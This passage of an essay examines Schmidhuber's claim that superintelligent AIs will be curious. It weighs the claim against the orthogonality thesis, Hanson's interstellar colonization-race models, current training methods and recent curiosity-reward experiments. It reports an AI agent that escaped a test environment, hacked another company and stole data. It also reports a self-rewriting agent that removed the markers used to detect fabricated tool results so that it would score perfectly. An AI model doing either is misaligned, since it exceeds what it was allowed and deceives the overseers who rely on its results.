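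The metal-seeking AI would also lose interest sooner than an AI that values learning for its own sake. The latter would continue until it found no more patterns, which might take a very long time, while the metal-seeking AI would stop as soon as more knowledge wouldn't change its decisions. It would then have no reason to keep people available for study, so they would lose even the weak protection that being interesting might have given them.

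Schmidhuber describes both kinds of curiosity. In the podcast he predicts that AIs "will be scientists and curious", as if curiosity were part of their nature. Earlier in the conversation, he gives an engineering reason for it. An agent starts with a poor model of the world, so it needs a motive to try experiments that improve the model, which it can then use to earn its other rewards. This reason is much easier to defend, but it also means that designers can turn the curiosity down once the model is good enough.

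### The independence of intelligence and goals

In the 2012 paper that set out instrumental convergence, Bostrom also defended the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. If so, a superintelligence could want to understand the universe, cure diseases or make as many paperclips as possible.

Schmidhuber's work fits this thesis well. His Gödel machine, the program that rewrites itself after proving that a change will help, works with any utility function (any rule that scores outcomes). In July 2026 he told the Big Technology Podcast that intelligent behaviour means "finding better ways of achieving your goals", according to the machine transcript in StationLM's *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026). If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, knowing that an AI is very intelligent doesn't tell us which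 goals it has.

The thesis is about which minds are possible, and curious superintelligences are among them, so it doesn't show that Schmidhuber is wrong. Curious superintelligences might even be the most common kind, if the usual ways of training AIs produce them. But to argue that, he would need evidence about how people will train AIs, because he can't infer curiosity from intelligence alone.

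One reply is that a very intelligent AI wouldn't keep the goals it started with, just as adults give up many of the things they wanted as children. It might reflect on a dull goal, such as making paperclips, and replace it with a better one. But it could also outgrow curiosity, so this reply makes its later interests harder to predict.

### The 2011 interview

Schmidhuber's answers in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* fit badly with the claim that advanced AIs will be curious. The interviewer, who was surveying AI researchers by email, asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity, and Schmidhuber replied, "Low for the next few months". He also thought it quite likely that sometime in the next few decades an AI of roughly human level would make itself vastly more intelligent within hours or days.

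The interviewer also asked whether researchers should first work out how to make AI provably friendly. Schmidhuber answered by quoting one of his papers, in which he calls all attempts to ensure that only friendly AIs exist "doomed". He expects that once somebody publishes practical code for a self-improving AI, many users will give it many different goals, and that the laws of physics and the supply of resources will then determine which goals help AIs multiply and dominate the rest. In his view, the survivors will decide in hindsight which values are good, because only survivors can promote theirs.

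In this account, the goals come from users, and competition determines which goals last. By 2017 Schmidhuber expected AIs or automatic processes to generate many of the goals, but his Scientific American essay still describes a huge variety of AIs, each trying to survive, with partly conflicting and "quickly evolving" utility functions. Curiosity would be one goal among many and would last only if it helped the AIs that had it.

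Curiosity might well help an AI compete, up to a point. Animals that explore find food and escape routes, and an AI that learned nothing new would soon fall behind its rivals. But competition would favour curiosity only as long as its benefits outweighed the resources it used. An AI that spent a tenth of its resources on the history of human music would need to learn something useful from it.

A reader of the interview also pointed out that if one AI could become vastly superhuman within days, it might take control before any competition began, and the future would then depend on that AI's goals. Another reader replied that the world is big and that an AI without robots could run into practical obstacles. Schmidhuber's recent remarks support the second reader. In the July 2026 podcast, he estimated that robots had become perhaps three times better in 25 years, while computing had become about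 a million times cheaper in 30. If AIs need better robots before they can expand, rivals will have more time to catch up.

### How competition could select for speed

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what such a competition would do to settlers travelling between the stars. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that the settlers have varied goals, that nobody can control them from a distance, and that a star belongs to whoever arrives first. At each star, the settlers build up an industry and then launch "seeds", small craft that can start new colonies. The average number of new colonies from each old one, if the stars ahead are empty, is

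G = N/A

where N is the number of seeds launched and A is the number needed for one to survive the journey. Faster seeds hit dust harder and are more likely to fail, so A rises with speed.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds. If they fly slowly and one in ten survives, it founds 100 new colonies. If they fly so fast that only one in 1,000 survives, it founds just one, but that one reaches the next star first, and its descendants do the same. Any group at the front that founds more than one new colony per colony (G above 1) could go a little faster, still replace itself and pull ahead. After many generations, the groups left at the front are those that have given up everything else for speed and have G equal to 1.

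According to Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, these settlers would spend almost nothing on luxuries, make their colonies grow as fast as possible and ignore what happened to a star system after their seeds had left. Studying the local wildlife out of pure curiosity would be a luxury. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes something similar in the spread of farming on Earth. Early farmers were more malnourished and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it.

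Hanson's model also predicts that some star systems among the colonized ones will remain unused, because they have too few resources to support fast growth. This gives little reason to expect that the Earth would be spared, since the settlers would start there. In the cases Hanson could solve, settlers don't launch their seeds until growth at home has slowed. By then, they would already have used much of what was easy to reach in the solar system.

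But his model is about journeys of many light years, and he gave only "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. Inside the solar system, competition has much less time to take effect, because growing to use the Sun's whole output takes only about 44 doublings. An AI that grows 1 per cent more slowly because it spends some of its income on useless study would still have 74 per cent as much as its rival by then. If it gave up only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, it would fall behind by about one part in 70 million.

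The early years are more dangerous, because almost all industry will still be on Earth. Suppose one AI stops building solar cells when they cover 1 per cent of the land, to spare people's farms, while its rival keeps doubling its own every year. After six years, the rival's cells cover 64 per cent of the land and produce 64 times as much power as the first AI's. An AI that was considerate at this stage could lose the competition before either side had much industry in space.

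### Ways to stop such a race

Hanson thinks the outcome depends on how well our descendants coordinate during a crucial period, which begins when competing groups can first send settlers to other stars. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, its inhabitants can use better technology to overtake and punish anyone who breaks the rules. Once progress there slows, settlers who are far enough away can ignore them, so any agreement would have to come early.

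Assadi names three things that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong agreements between many powers, or weapons that favour defence so much that each group can safely live as it likes. If competition wins whenever all three are missing, the chance of this is at least the chance that none of them appears. Suppose the chance of having no world government is 70 per cent, the chance of having no strong agreements in that case is 60 per cent, and the chance that defence then fails too is 50 per cent. Competition would decide the future with a probability of at least

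0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21 per cent

Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures. The calculation is meant to show that someone would have to be very confident about at least one of the three to rule this future out.

AIs could make control easier because they needn't grow old and hand power to successors with other values. They could also compare copies of their goals to correct errors, or restore an earlier version if the goals had changed. This would remove much of the variation that competition depends on. But Schmidhuber expects a great variety of goals that change quickly.

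A patient AI could also keep its values without any agreement, by expanding as fast as its rivals and turning to what it cares about only when there is nothing left to claim. Adding this instruction to a seed would hardly slow it down. *Space races* makes a related point about settlement by probes that fly directly to distant galaxies. This takes few generations, so evolution has fewer chances to change the settlers' goals, although competition for speed might still change their strategy. Patience could therefore preserve an AI's curiosity, but during the race the AI would still use the Earth just as its rivals did.

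Competition may also reward cooperation. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that when each extra unit of resources is worth less than the one before, fighting over the last units gains little, so evolution can favour fairness. It also notes that colonization can't stay exponential, because every colony takes up space. In the July 2026 podcast, Schmidhuber similarly said that selfish robots will learn to help each other if they have tasks none of them can do alone.

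Both arguments are reasons to expect some peace among AIs. They are weaker reasons to expect peace between AIs and people, who may have little to offer once robots can do every job. Some goals also don't have diminishing returns. For example, an AI with an encryption machine wouldn't face them.

### How companies train AIs in 2026

Companies train their leading models in stages. First, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing and computer code. Then the company rewards it for solving tasks, such as mathematics problems and programming jobs that a computer can check. The company also rewards behaviour that people approve of, such as giving helpful answers and refusing dangerous requests.

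In the first stage of training, the model is in effect a compressor, but it has no controller that looks for new data, because the company chooses its training data. Schmidhuber makes much the same distinction in the StationLM transcript. He answers "a clear no" when asked whether a large language model by itself leads to human-level AI, because human-level AI also needs a second network that uses the model to plan and act. The later stages of training do teach the model to act, but for rewards the company chooses.

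Models trained this way have become very capable without choosing their own goals. The journalist Schlak (July 2026) reported in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Anthropic's developers were using AI to write more than 80 per cent of the code for their AI systems. This doesn't refute Schmidhuber, because models with more freedom to choose their goals might be smarter still. But it shows that companies can build very capable AIs, and earn a lot of money from them, without giving them that freedom.

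These models often sound curious, but that is weak evidence that they are. Schmidhuber points out that they can talk convincingly about consciousness because they have read so much about it, and the same applies to curiosity. Developers may also want a model to seem curious. Anthropic, for example, hopes its Claude models will have traits such as curiosity, warmth and calm.

Schlak also describes a security incident that OpenAI disclosed that month. An AI agent escaped from a protected test environment, reached the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data. So an AI can do things nobody asked for even when people have chosen its tasks. But the incident isn't good evidence of curiosity, because an AI that was only trying to finish its task might have done the same.

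### Experiments with curiosity rewards

Researchers have started to add curiosity to language models, mostly to make them better at assigned tasks. In *CDE*, Dai, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and gave them a bonus for exploring. One version of the bonus was larger when the model had assigned a low probability to its own answer. Another was larger when several estimates of how well the model was doing differed. The bonuses raised scores on a difficult American school competition by about three percentage points. Like the rewards for Schmidhuber's 1990 agents, they were based on surprise and uncertainty, not learning progress.

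In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu, Yue and colleagues (2025) let a model invent its own exercises. It wrote short programming puzzles and then tried to solve them, while a computer checked the answers. For each puzzle, the part of the training that taught it to invent puzzles used the reward

r = 1 − p, or 0 if p = 0

where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, one that it solves half the time earns 0.5, and one that it always or never solves earns nothing. With no exercises written by people, a model with seven billion connections improved its average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent.

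This is quite close to Schmidhuber's idea of an AI that sets its own problems, but the reward depends on how hard a puzzle is now, not on how much the model learns from it. When the researchers removed the reward for inventing good puzzles and trained the model only to solve puzzles, its overall score fell by just 1.4 points.

*MAGELLAN*, by Gaven, Romac, Carta and colleagues (2025), comes closer to rewarding progress itself. A small language model had to reach goals, many of them impossible, in a text-based world where it could grow plants and raise animals. It learned to estimate how quickly its success rate was changing for each goal, and practised the ones where the change was fastest. This was the only method tested that enabled the model to master all the achievable goals. But progress only guided the model's choice of what to practise. The researchers had written the list of goals,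 and the model still got its reward for reaching them.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies selection to programs that rewrite themselves. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, lets it change its own code and tests the new version. It is more likely to pick agents with high scores, but also those with few descendants, so that it keeps trying unusual designs. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent, while the language model inside the agents stayed the same.

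The researchers, not the agents, chose the tests that decided which versions counted as good. In a separate experiment, they tried to stop an agent from making up the results of its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results. Selection favoured whatever raised the score, as one would expect from Schmidhuber's 2011 answer.

None of these systems gets its final reward from understanding the world. Curiosity helps them learn, but people choose what they learn about and can remove the curiosity reward when training ends. The benefits have been modest so far, as in Mittal and Gupta's grid puzzles. Developers therefore have a reason to use some curiosity in training, but not yet a strong reason to make it an AI's main goal.

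In September 2026 Schmidhuber became chief scientific adviser to the Tokyo company Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026) says the company is laying the groundwork for systems that do research, make discoveries, rewrite their own code and interact with the physical world. Such systems would be very close to Schmidhuber's artificial scientists, although the uses the announcement mentions are better supply chains and industrial robots.

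The American startup Recursive Superintelligence has raised more than $650 million to build an AI that poses and solves its own research questions, according to Schlak. Jeff Clune, one of its founders, puts the chance of a self-improving AI at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AIs are not yet good enough at judging their own results. An AI needs to be able to tell whether an experiment has worked before it can safely choose the next one.
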